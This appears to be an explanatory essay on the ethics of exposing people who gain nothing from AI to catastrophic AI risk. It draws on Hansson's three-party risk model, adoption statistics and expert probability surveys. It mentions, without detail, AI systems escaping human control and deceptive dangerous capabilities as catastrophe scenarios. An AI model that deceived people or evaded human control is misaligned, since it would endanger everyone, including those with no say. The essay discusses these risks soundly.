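# People exposed to AI catastrophe who receive none of its benefits

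## The people in question and the three roles in a risk decision

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. "General-purpose" means one model can write software, summarize a contract and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older AI systems mostly did a single job. Leaders of these firms, along with many independent researchers, have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe: mass death, the lasting collapse of systems that people depend on, a permanent loss of human control, or extinction. The harm would extend beyond the firms' customers and could reach people who have never used AI and get no benefit from it.

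Suppose a farmer in a low-income country grows maize on a small plot, has no internet access and doesn't use AI. Suppose also that she gets no benefit from its use elsewhere, such as cheaper medicine or better seed. (This is a strong assumption, and it may fit fewer real people than one would guess.) A translator in Berlin pays for a chatbot subscription and finishes her work sooner. An investor owns part of the firm that makes the chatbot, and that holding may grow in value. If the firm's technology helps someone start a pandemic, all three may die of it, though the farmer will have gained nothing from the technology.

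### What the firms and the experts worry about

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is more detailed and includes contributions from over 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, though the experts kept full discretion over the text.

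The Report's risks fall under three headings, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Malicious use ranges from ordinary crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include unreliability and a possible loss of control. Systemic risks concern the labor market and human autonomy.

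Both of the gravest items are unsettled. Producing biological or chemical weapons involves practical barriers, and how much AI adds to the real-world danger remains quite uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* describes loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, with control expensive or even impossible to regain. Some experts call this implausible, and others think it likely enough to worry about.

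Much of the list hardly concerns the farmer. A chatbot that gives misleading medical advice harms the person who believes it, and ASIS International describes the results of such failures as physical or psychological harm, legal liability or financial loss for users. Staying away from AI protects a person fairly well against these everyday failures, but it does very little against catastrophic ones such as an engineered pathogen, which would spread among subscribers and non-subscribers alike.

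Experts seem to agree that people who don't use AI are also vulnerable to its risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and "affected stakeholders" both received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, who need not use AI directly. Developers typically received 3 to 4, because the experts were thinking of lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation more than direct harm.

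This measures the farmer's position only loosely. The category includes both her and an office worker in a rich country whose employer screens job applications with AI. The experts rated exposure and sensitivity to harm, so their ratings don't measure who gains.

### Three roles and seven questions

Standard risk analysis leaves out who gains as well. The analyst multiplies the probability of a bad event by its severity and gets an expected loss. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people:

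0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 expected death.

The answer is the same whether those 10,000 people are the plant's shareholders, its customers, or villagers across a border who buy no electricity from it.

Goodall thinks this is a real defect and illustrates it with a patent for self-driving cars. A car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To reduce total expected harm, the software steers a little closer to the small car, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. Total safety may well improve, but the software has shifted risk from one group of drivers to another, and nobody asked for their consent.

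In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that ethics should look less at risks, as pairs of a probability and a severity, and more at the acts of taking and imposing risks. Unlike a probability, an act involves someone who performs it with some intention, and particular people who receive the danger and the gains.

Hansson and his co-author Hermansson had already given this idea a usable form in 2007, in what they call a three-party model. The parties are really roles:

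- The *risk-exposed* are those whom the harm would strike if it came, whether or not they know of the risk.
- A *beneficiary* is someone whom the risky activity makes better off, compared with some stated alternative.
- The *decision-maker* chooses whether to run the risk and how large it will be.

A person holds each of these roles only in relation to a particular risk, and can hold two or all three at once. The farmer decides about the pesticide on her own field, benefits from it, and is exposed to it.

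Hermansson and Hansson then pose seven questions about how the roles relate. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, explain each of them in the course of applying the model to a new type of nuclear plant. In slightly shortened form:

1. How far do the risk-exposed benefit from their exposure?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
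3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide about it?
5. Do they have access to all the relevant information?
6. Are there risk-exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

The farmer, by stipulation, does not benefit. The firm's decision-makers do benefit from a business that exposes her, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat as a reason to doubt how far the public can trust such people. They also point out that people exposed to risks sometimes help decide what they are exposed to, as when a community in a democracy chooses one type of power plant over another. The translator has a little of this influence, because she can cancel her subscription and vote for politicians who want stricter rules. The farmer can do neither, since she has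 no subscription and cannot vote in the countries where the firms are based.

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand count information as relevant if knowing it would affect what a person does or decides about the risk. This works for a family that could move away from a reactor, but less well for the farmer. She could do almost nothing differently, so almost no information would count as relevant, and one could report that she already has all she needs. It seems better to include whatever she would need in order to object.

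The farmer also differs from people whom nobody can include. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand's example is future generations, who cannot answer because they do not exist yet. The farmer could answer, though reaching her would take an interpreter and some money.

The model gives the least help with fairness because Hermansson and Hansson deliberately let the analyst choose the moral theory that defines a fair distribution. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand choose one based on basic capabilities, Amartya Sen's term for what people are actually able to do and be. Someone with a different theory could answer all seven questions about the same farmer and reach a different verdict. An analyst can therefore use the model to describe her position quite precisely without establishing that anyone has wronged her.

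### Which combinations of roles are troubling

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, built a three-step procedure around the roles. The analyst first identifies the people concerned and marks which roles each of them holds. Next she classifies the roles and their combinations in more detail and picks out the ethically problematic ones. Finally, she deliberates on four main questions: whether the risk is worth it for each individual, how risks and benefits fall across groups, whose rights are at stake, and who holds power over whom. In this step she also considers minor roles, such as those of experts and journalists. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement a traditional analysis of probabilities and severities, not replace it.

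Here is the first step for the farmer, the translator and the investor, with two people from inside the firm added. The risk is an AI catastrophe large enough to reach anyone.

| Person | Risk-exposed | Beneficiary | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer without internet access | yes | no (by stipulation) | no |
| Paying user | yes | yes | no |
| Investor in the firm | yes | yes | partly |
| Employee of the firm | yes | yes | partly |
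| Chief executive of the firm | yes | yes | yes |

"Partly" covers very different amounts of influence. A large investor may be able to pressure the board, while someone with a few shares in a pension fund decides nothing. An engineer can refuse a task, raise an alarm or resign, but usually doesn't set the release date. Only the farmer has just one "yes". A person in her position is an *exposed non-beneficiary*, someone who is risk-exposed but neither a beneficiary nor a decision-maker.

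Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) give a worked example of the second step in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*. They apply Hansson's method to rollups, services that process cryptocurrency transactions in bulk and then record them on a main blockchain. They single out two combinations of roles as ethically problematic. One is deciding and benefiting without matching exposure to the risk. People in that position have an incentive to take risks with what belongs to others, and those who bear the losses have no way to hold them to account. The other is exposure alone, which is the farmer's position. Ishmaev and colleagues see this as a threat to people's rights, in particular the right not to have risks imposed on them without recourse.

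The companies that run rollups are insulated from the worst losses, which fall on users, but a chief executive whose AI product causes human extinction dies along with everyone else. So nobody in the table above decides and benefits without also being exposed to the risk. One might expect the chief executive to be careful because his own life is at stake.

It is some comfort, but I̶ ̶t̶h̶i̶n̶k̶ less than it first appears.

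[Correction: the line above contains two stray struck-out words. It should read "It is some comfort, but less than it first appears."]

The chief executive weighs the danger against a fortune, a place in history and perhaps medical advances that he expects to live to see. He could accept some probability of disaster on purely selfish grounds, even if the disaster would kill both him and the farmer. The farmer has no benefit to weigh against the danger, so any probability above zero is a loss for her. Catastrophes short of extinction may also harm her more than him, because money buys some protection when essential systems fail.

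The line between the farmer and the translator is also less sharp than the table suggests, because a trivial benefit changes a person's entry in the table without changing her situation much. Ishmaev and colleagues discuss a user who saves a little on one cheap transaction and in return accepts a small chance of losing a large sum. They argue that although she is formally a beneficiary, she is in substance close to someone who is only exposed. The same is true of a person who once asked a free chatbot for a recipe, and it would be true of the farmer if she heard a single AI-assisted weather forecast on the radio.

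In 86.0% of the 129 projects that Ishmaev and colleagues examined, operators could change the underlying contracts instantly, which gave users no time to withdraw their money first. A delay before changes take effect would let users get out, but it would not help the farmer, who never joined anything and has nowhere to withdraw to.

Business ethicists call people with a claim on a firm's attention "stakeholders". R. Edward Freeman's broad definition includes anyone who can affect the firm or whom the firm affects. Max Clarkson defined stakeholders by the risk they bear, including risk that a firm's activities place on them without their choice. The farmer qualifies under both definitions, though it doesn't follow that the firm owes her at least as much as it owes a customer.

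Her case therefore leaves three questions open. The first is who is actually in this position, since her lack of benefits and her exposure to a catastrophe were only assumptions in the example. The second is whether imposing the risk on such people wrongs them, even if the world as a whole comes out ahead. The third is what they are entitled to if it does: a share of the gains, a say in the decision, a smaller risk, or an end to the activity.

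## What it means to receive no benefit from AI

So far the farmer gets nothing from AI by assumption. Whether any real person is in her position depends on what counts as a benefit, and the word covers at least four things:

- *Use*: she uses an AI product herself, as the translator in Berlin does.
- *Income*: she earns from AI, through wages, shares, or public services that taxes on the industry pay for.
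- *Indirect gain*: other people's use of AI leaves her better off, for example because a nurse catches a mistake.
- *Prospect*: she has a real chance of gaining later, even if nothing has reached her yet.

A person who neither uses AI nor earns income from it can easily still receive the other two kinds of benefit. For example, a retired bus driver who has never opened a chatbot and owns no shares may have a bank that blocks a fraudulent payment with AI and a hospital that reads his scan with it, and he may live long enough to take a drug that AI helped to find. Saying that someone receives no benefit from AI is therefore a strong claim, because it requires ruling out all four kinds.

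Whether a person benefits from AI also depends on what they lose because of it. A copywriter who gets a quicker diagnosis thanks to AI and then loses her job to it probably does not benefit overall.

### Who uses AI

About 2 billion people are offline, according to *Facts and Figures 2026*, the yearly count by the UN agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). The share of people who use the internet is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Being offline rules out most use of AI, but a son with a phone can still ask a chatbot a question for his mother.

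Many people who are online don't use AI either. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age people (aged 15 to 64) used a generative AI product, one that produces text, images or code, in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 27.5% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. The last column below comes from a report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) on a newer edition of Microsoft's report.

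| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap between North and South (percentage points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but AI use has grown at nearly the same proportional pace in the North and the South. The South's rate was 57% of the North's at the start of the table and 56% at the end. The South gained about three percentage points in roughly a year. At that pace, half of its working-age people would be using AI in about eleven years, though this is a crude extrapolation and new technologies often speed up after a slow start.

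Nobody counted these users one by one. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft derives the figures. The starting point is telemetry, the anonymized usage data that Windows computers transmit to the company unless their owners opt out. From this they work out what share of active users visit sites such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and then they scale up:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor.

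As an invented example, suppose 20% of a country's active Windows users visit AI sites and the adjustment for devices is 0.4. Then 0.20 × 0.4 = 8% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If the country's mobile web traffic is 1.5 times its desktop traffic, the method adds 1.5 × 8% = 12% for phones. Some people use AI on both, so Misra and colleagues subtract an overlap of 8% × 12%, or about 1%, and arrive at 19%. They concede that the real overlap is probably larger, which would make the total slightly too high. They also have to assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their time online.

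The method is least reliable for countries like the farmer's. Misra and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 for the device adjustment, because countries with very few computers would otherwise get unrealistically low estimates. Many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have too little data for a separate estimate and are given a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia therefore all have the same figure, 6.37%. Because so few Burundians are online, that figure would imply that 55% of those with internet access use AI, compared with 46% of Norwegians with access. This is almost certainly an artifact of the averaging.

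Estimates of AI use have errors in both directions. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), a single visit to one of 19 AI tools makes someone a user, but using AI features inside other software doesn't. The total therefore includes people who tried ChatGPT once and got little from it, and may leave out an accountant whose spreadsheet program writes her formulas. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is thin, and Chinese official statistics put use in China far above Microsoft's 16.4%, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*.

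Microsoft also sells AI, including Copilot, one of the 19 tools, so it benefits from the idea that the world's problem is too little AI. Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* mentions that the United Arab Emirates, which tops Microsoft's ranking, is an important partner in which the company plans to invest $15 billion. These interests don't show that the figures are wrong. Microsoft publishes its method and its estimates for each country, though outsiders cannot check the telemetry. The precision hardly matters for the farmer's case, because most working-age people would still be non-users even if the true world figure were double the estimate.

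### Why people do not use it

Non-users have little in common apart from not using AI. Some, like the farmer, have no electricity or no internet. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics, which include electricity, an internet connection and digital skills. In the Global South, about 89% of people have electricity, 66% have internet access and 48% have basic digital skills.

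People without a connection usually have no income from AI either. As of June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the world's data center capacity and low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to the World Bank story *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026). Little of the industry's investment, wages or tax revenue can therefore arise near the farmer. Any benefit to her will come through other people's use of AI or at a later date.

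Others have a mobile signal, but price or language keeps them from using AI. Mahler and colleagues report that in poorer countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of an average person's total budget, and food takes about 60%. Data would use up over a third of the money left after food, which also has to cover school fees, medicine and clothes. ITU instead measures price against national income per head and finds a median of 6.1% in the least developed countries, still three times the usual affordability target. Microsoft reports that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

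Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is a lack of internet access. Misra and colleagues looked at 15 countries with very low internet use and found that 23% of the people online there used AI, compared with 20% in other countries. In Zambia, an estimated 12% of all working-age people used AI, but 34% of those online did. They conclude that demand already exists and that the main barrier is access. However, Mahler and colleagues cite web traffic data in which internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries.

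Both findings can be true. Misra and colleagues estimate how many people use AI at all, while the traffic data measure how often people visit one website, and they cover different groups of countries. But Misra and colleagues extrapolate from people who own Windows computers, and the few who own one in a poor country are probably richer and better educated than other people online there. So a cheap connection might bring the farmer less than the Zambian figure suggests. Misra and colleagues also warn that newly connected people may have weaker digital skills.

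People excluded by price or language have better prospects than the farmer, because both barriers can fall. OpenAI's models, for example, improved from about 50% to 80% on a Japanese-language knowledge test between 2023 and 2024, and the share of Japanese people using AI rose by about a third between mid-2025 and early 2026. Microsoft thinks the models' better Japanese contributed to that rise. But Japan is a rich market, and AI firms have much less to gain from improving their models' Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi.

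A third group could pay for AI and connect to it, but rules block their access. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their published lists of supported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies majority-owned by entities from such places, wherever the companies operate. Governments block access too, as China does with ChatGPT.

These people often use AI anyway. DeepSeek, a Chinese firm with a free chatbot and openly available models, has its strongest adoption in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. A student in Tehran who writes her essays with DeepSeek benefits from AI, but she may get nothing from OpenAI, and a catastrophe caused by OpenAI's models could still kill her. Whether "no benefit" describes her depends on whether the question is about the industry or one firm.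 If her complaint is against OpenAI, it seems odd for OpenAI to answer that she benefits from a competitor's product. OpenAI could reply that she benefits indirectly because DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's research, but it would have to show this.

Some people could use AI but don't want to. The United States has near-universal electricity and most of the leading AI firms, but only 31.3% of its working-age people used generative AI in early 2026. Telemetry records visits but not people's reasons for using or avoiding AI, so it cannot distinguish those who object to AI on principle from those who have never seen the point of it.

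Someone who chooses not to use AI, such as a novelist who refuses chatbots, can hardly complain that AI firms have denied her their product. But she can still object to the danger, much as someone who never flies can object to living under a flight path. It would also be strange to count the unused option as a benefit to her, since an option is worth something only to a person who might take it up. She probably does benefit indirectly, through banks and hospitals that use AI, so people like her in rich countries usually do receive some benefit.

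### Gains that arrive through other people

Most non-users therefore count as receiving no benefit only if they gain nothing indirectly. There have been at least two attempts to measure such indirect gains in poorer countries.

The first comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record and alerts them to possible mistakes. The clinician can ignore the alerts. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't, and independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper estimates that using the tool across Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic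 errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

The patients didn't have to own a phone or know that AI was involved, which makes this a very clear example of indirect gain. However, several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ by a statistically significant margin, so the study is stronger evidence of fewer errors than of better health. The patients were also in a capital city and could get to a clinic with electronic records, while the farmer may live a day's travel from one.

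In the second case, AI reached people much more like her. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent text messages with AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The date matters because a farmer who sows too early can lose the seed to a dry spell, and one who sows late loses part of the season. When the ministry later surveyed farmers by telephone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% said they had changed their planting decisions, mostly about when to prepare the land or sow.

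A survey like this has no comparison group, so it can't show whether harvests improved. There is better evidence that monsoon forecasts in general affect what farmers do. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig and colleagues (2024) report a randomized trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, using a forecast that did not come from the new AI weather models. Farmers planted less land when they learned that the rains would come later than they had expected, and spent more on inputs when the news was good. So a text message of this kind can be worth real money to a small farmer without internet access. But she needs a phone, and in low-income countries only 57% of people aged 10 and over own one, according to ITU.

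People who don't use AI might also benefit from it through teachers who do. In middle-income countries, information technology workers and teachers together account for nearly three-quarters of AI use, according to Mahler and colleagues. A child whose teacher plans lessons with AI might learn more, although the usage data don't measure this.

Economic history gives some reason to expect such gains to be common. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology as profit between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly as lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, firms will keep a small fraction of the value they create, and critics who say that firms take the gains while everyone else bears the danger are wrong about how the gains are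 divided.

This is a strong point against using "no benefit" carelessly, but it applies less clearly to the farmer than to the translator. Nordhaus's consumers were mostly buyers in the American economy. Lower prices help people in proportion to what they buy, and the farmer buys little and grows much of her own food. His figure is also an average over many technologies, so it doesn't show how the gains from any one of them spread.

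In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri followed 25 technologies over two centuries. They measured separately how long each technology took to arrive in a country and how widely people there used it afterwards. Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner after rich countries than they once did, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown.

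Mobile internet seems to be a recent example of a technology that is widely available but not widely used in poor countries. A 3G or better signal reaches 97% of the world's population, according to ITU, but only about a third of people in low-income countries use the internet. Similarly, a government minister could truthfully say that AI has arrived in the farmer's country even if nothing in her village changes for twenty years.

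The farmer's chance of benefiting should therefore count for less than a forecast for her country would suggest. Even a confident projection of national growth, such as the IMF's, leaves open who will receive the gains and when. If she is 50 and the gains reach her district when she is 75, she may not be alive to enjoy them. Her granddaughter is much more likely to benefit. The farmer may care more about that than about anything AI could do for her, but the benefit would go to her granddaughter, who is also exposed to the danger.

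### Compared with what?

A benefit is a difference between two situations. So far, this section has mostly compared the present with a world without AI, which serves as the *baseline*. With a different baseline, the same person can count as losing from AI rather than gaining.

Suppose AI helps plant breeders develop a better maize seed that adds $50 a year to the farmer's income. The seed reaches her in 2032 if firms develop AI as fast as they can, or in 2037 if they go more slowly and test more carefully. Fast development gives her $50 every year from 2032 onward compared with a world without AI, but a total of $250 compared with slower development, because she gets the seed five years sooner.

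If fast development is also more dangerous, those $250 are all she receives for the extra danger. She might well think it too little, in which case fast AI leaves her better off than no AI and worse off than slow AI. A firm that points to the seed and a critic who points to the danger could both be right about her, because they have different baselines in mind. (The example assumes that going slowly only delays the seed. If it meant that nobody ever developed the seed, the comparison would look quite different.)

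The choice of baseline also affects the Indian and Kenyan cases. The monsoon forecasts came from specialized weather models, including one from Google and one from a European forecasting center. Such models cannot help anyone design a pathogen, and the farmers could still have received their text messages if governments had stopped all work on the most capable general-purpose models. The farmers benefited from AI, but it is hard to see that benefit as coming from the work that might cause a catastrophe, even though Google does both kinds of work.

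AI Consult is different because it ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, so patients in Nairobi did gain from a frontier firm's main line of work. But clinics could go on using GPT-4o even if nobody ever trained a more powerful model. The danger that worries people comes mostly from the models that firms are building now and will build next. Patients stand to gain from those models only to the extent that they improve on the tool the clinics already have. That improvement might be large if a newer model catches errors that GPT-4o misses, but the study provides no evidence on this.

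For poorer countries, Mahler and colleagues favor "Small AI", lightweight programs that can run on an ordinary phone with little or no connection, such as one that identifies a crop disease from a photograph. If the most useful AI for a farmer is small, then much of her benefit doesn't require frontier AI. But developers often build small models by training them on the output of large ones, and in that case frontier work does contribute. How much it contributes would have to be assessed for each product.

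The right baseline depends on the question. A world without AI is a suitable comparison for deciding whether the technology as a whole has been good for someone. If the question is whether a firm may take a particular risk, the natural comparison is with what would happen if it didn't, which is usually slower or safer development rather than none. Anyone who claims that AI does or doesn't benefit the farmer should name the alternative they have in mind.

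### A usable meaning of "no benefit"

Taken literally, "no benefit" describes very few people, because even one text message about rain or a slightly cheaper bag of fertilizer counts as a benefit. A critic who insists that these people receive nothing will lose the argument to the first counterexample. But such a counterexample shows very little, because few people would think a text message makes up for a chance of dying in an engineered pandemic.

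Calling someone a non-beneficiary is more defensible when what she gets from AI is too little, too uncertain or too late to count as a return for the risk. A farmer who gets only a weather forecast from AI gains too little. If someone's only link to AI is that her country's economy may grow faster, her own share of that growth is too uncertain. A cure that might take thirty years is likely to come too late for a woman of 70.

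This definition would no longer distinguish non-beneficiaries from other people if the danger were great enough, because almost any benefit would be too small to make up for it. Even the translator in Berlin would count as a non-beneficiary.

Distinguishing a poor return from no return avoids this problem. A miner whose wage is too low for the danger of his work gets a return, but an unfair one. A villager next to the mine who once received a free calendar from the company gets no return, because nobody would consider the calendar compensation for living with the dust. The translator resembles the miner, since AI makes a real difference to her working life, while the farmer resembles the villager.

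A patient at Penda whose clinician avoided a fatal mistake because of an AI alert has received about the largest benefit there is, so it is false to say that she receives no benefit from AI. The next patient in the waiting room, whose diagnosis would have been right anyway, got only a slightly lower chance of an error. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a token benefit or a substantial one.

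Nobody has counted the people who fit this narrower description. The number could be lower than the 2 billion people who are offline, because some of them have received a useful forecast on a basic phone or live near a clinic with a tool like AI Consult. It could also be higher, because hundreds of millions of people are online but get little or no benefit from AI. The number will change as forecasts, medicines and cheaper phones spread, and someone who gets no benefit in 2026 may get some by 2036.

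## Who is exposed to an AI catastrophe and who is protected

A person who gets nothing from AI is an exposed non-beneficiary only if an AI catastrophe could reach her. Extinction would threaten the farmer, the translator and the investor from the pandemic example equally. In a catastrophe that most people survive, the farmer would probably fare worse than the other two, although she would hardly notice a few kinds of disaster.

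### How the harm would spread

| Catastrophe | Whom it would reach | What would protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Nothing |
| Permanent loss of human control | Everyone, sooner or later | Very little |
| Engineered pandemic | Anyone the pathogen infects | Vaccines, hospitals, being able to stay at home |
| Attack on power or finance | People who depend on those systems, directly or through trade | Engineers, spare parts, savings, food stocks |
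| Seizure of power with AI's help | People under the new rulers, and perhaps their neighbors | Courts, a free press, soldiers who refuse orders |

Money can't protect anyone from extinction, and German citizenship would probably offer little protection if humanity permanently lost control of its AI systems. Pandemics, blackouts and coups leave most people alive, and a country's resources then matter a great deal. Germany has intensive care beds, engineers who can restart a power grid, and a government that can borrow money to support people during the crisis. The farmer's country has much less of each.

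A rough way to compare two people is to multiply:

exposure = probability of the catastrophe × vulnerability.

Vulnerability here means how badly a catastrophe would harm a particular person if it happened. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years and would kill 2% of people like the translator and 5% of people like the farmer. The farmer's chance of dying in the pandemic is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, which is two and a half times the translator's 0.02%. If there is also a 0.5% chance of extinction, which would kill them both, the farmer's total risk rises to 0.55% and the translator's to 0.52%, so they are in almost the same danger.

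These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The larger the share of the danger that comes from extinction, the less a person's wealth affects their exposure. So a critic who thinks extinction is the main thing to fear from AI can't also claim that the poor are far more exposed than everyone else, because that would be true only if survivable catastrophes made up most of the danger.

Poverty doesn't always make people more vulnerable, either. In a month-long blackout, the translator would lose her heating, her income and perhaps her running water, while a household that already lives without electricity would not be directly affected. The farmer might still suffer later, for example if the attack closed the port that her fertilizer comes through. People in poor cities would probably fare worst, because they rely on power grids, payment systems and imported grain, and they already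 spend most of their money on food.

Covid-19 vaccines are the best recent example of protection that went to the rich first. By mid-September 2021, about 60% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about 3% in low-income countries, according to a dashboard that the UN Development Programme ran with the World Health Organization and the University of Oxford. Rich countries had ordered doses in advance, in some cases several times as many as they needed. COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries, relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India stopped exporting vaccines that spring when its own epidemic surged.

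People died because of the delay. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022), by Oliver Watson and colleagues, uses a model of the epidemic to estimate that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. It estimates that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

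Covid also shows why vulnerability is hard to predict. *Assessing the Burden of COVID-19 in Developing Countries* (Levin et al., 2022) found that an infected person of a given age was about twice as likely to die in a developing country as in a rich one. But the share of all infected people who died was about the same in both, because developing countries have younger populations and Covid mostly killed old people. A pathogen that was as deadly to children as to old people would remove that advantage.

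### How likely the experts think it is

Past disasters give some evidence about vulnerability, but there are no records from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers usually ask experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which 272 specialists rated how vulnerable different groups are, also asked them for probabilities.

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the five years to late 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and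 163 experts rated each risk.

They also did it for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are and take no further AI-specific precautions. In the other, they take whatever precautions are practical and worth the cost. Here are the averages for four of the most severe risks, with 95% confidence intervals where the main text includes them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, business as usual | With practical precautions |
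|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

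The sum of these numbers would be meaningless because the categories overlap (a bioweapon that someone designs with AI could fall under either of the top two rows) and one disaster can set off another. It wouldn't show that a catastrophe is almost certain, and the researchers didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe is.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is also fairly low: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, and a cyberattack that expensive could ruin several insurance companies without the farmer hearing of it. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The two figures may be compatible, since 800 million deaths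 is hundreds of times the lower threshold, but which one is quoted makes a large difference.

The estimates may be too high even for the lower threshold. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and those who volunteer for a survey about it may worry more than their colleagues do. Specialists have also tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) have. The confidence intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the whole field is wrong. Many well-informed people do seem to take the possibility of a very large disaster within five years seriously, but their estimates are probably too uncertain for the decimal places to mean much.

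The vulnerability ratings have a different problem, which comes from how the researchers define exposure. They measure how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. That makes sense for a bank whose software might fail, but it means the farmer is barely exposed, because she neither uses AI nor depends on it. Experts gave agriculture only a low to moderate rating, along with other sectors in which AI is less common, even though a pathogen can reach a farm that uses no software. The definition of sensitivity, the other half of vulnerability, does include indirect harm, so the ratings don't leave the farmer out entirely.

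The experts rated the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable group, with a median of 2 out of 5 for most risks. They rated general-purpose AI developers 4 to 5 for their responsibility to deal with the risks, and members of the public 2 to 3. The researchers point out that in aviation and medicine, too, passengers and patients are vulnerable while engineers and manufacturers are responsible. But those industries also have binding standards, enforcement and liability, which give engineers and manufacturers a reason to be careful, whereas AI has few such rules so far.

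### The case that poorer countries have more to lose

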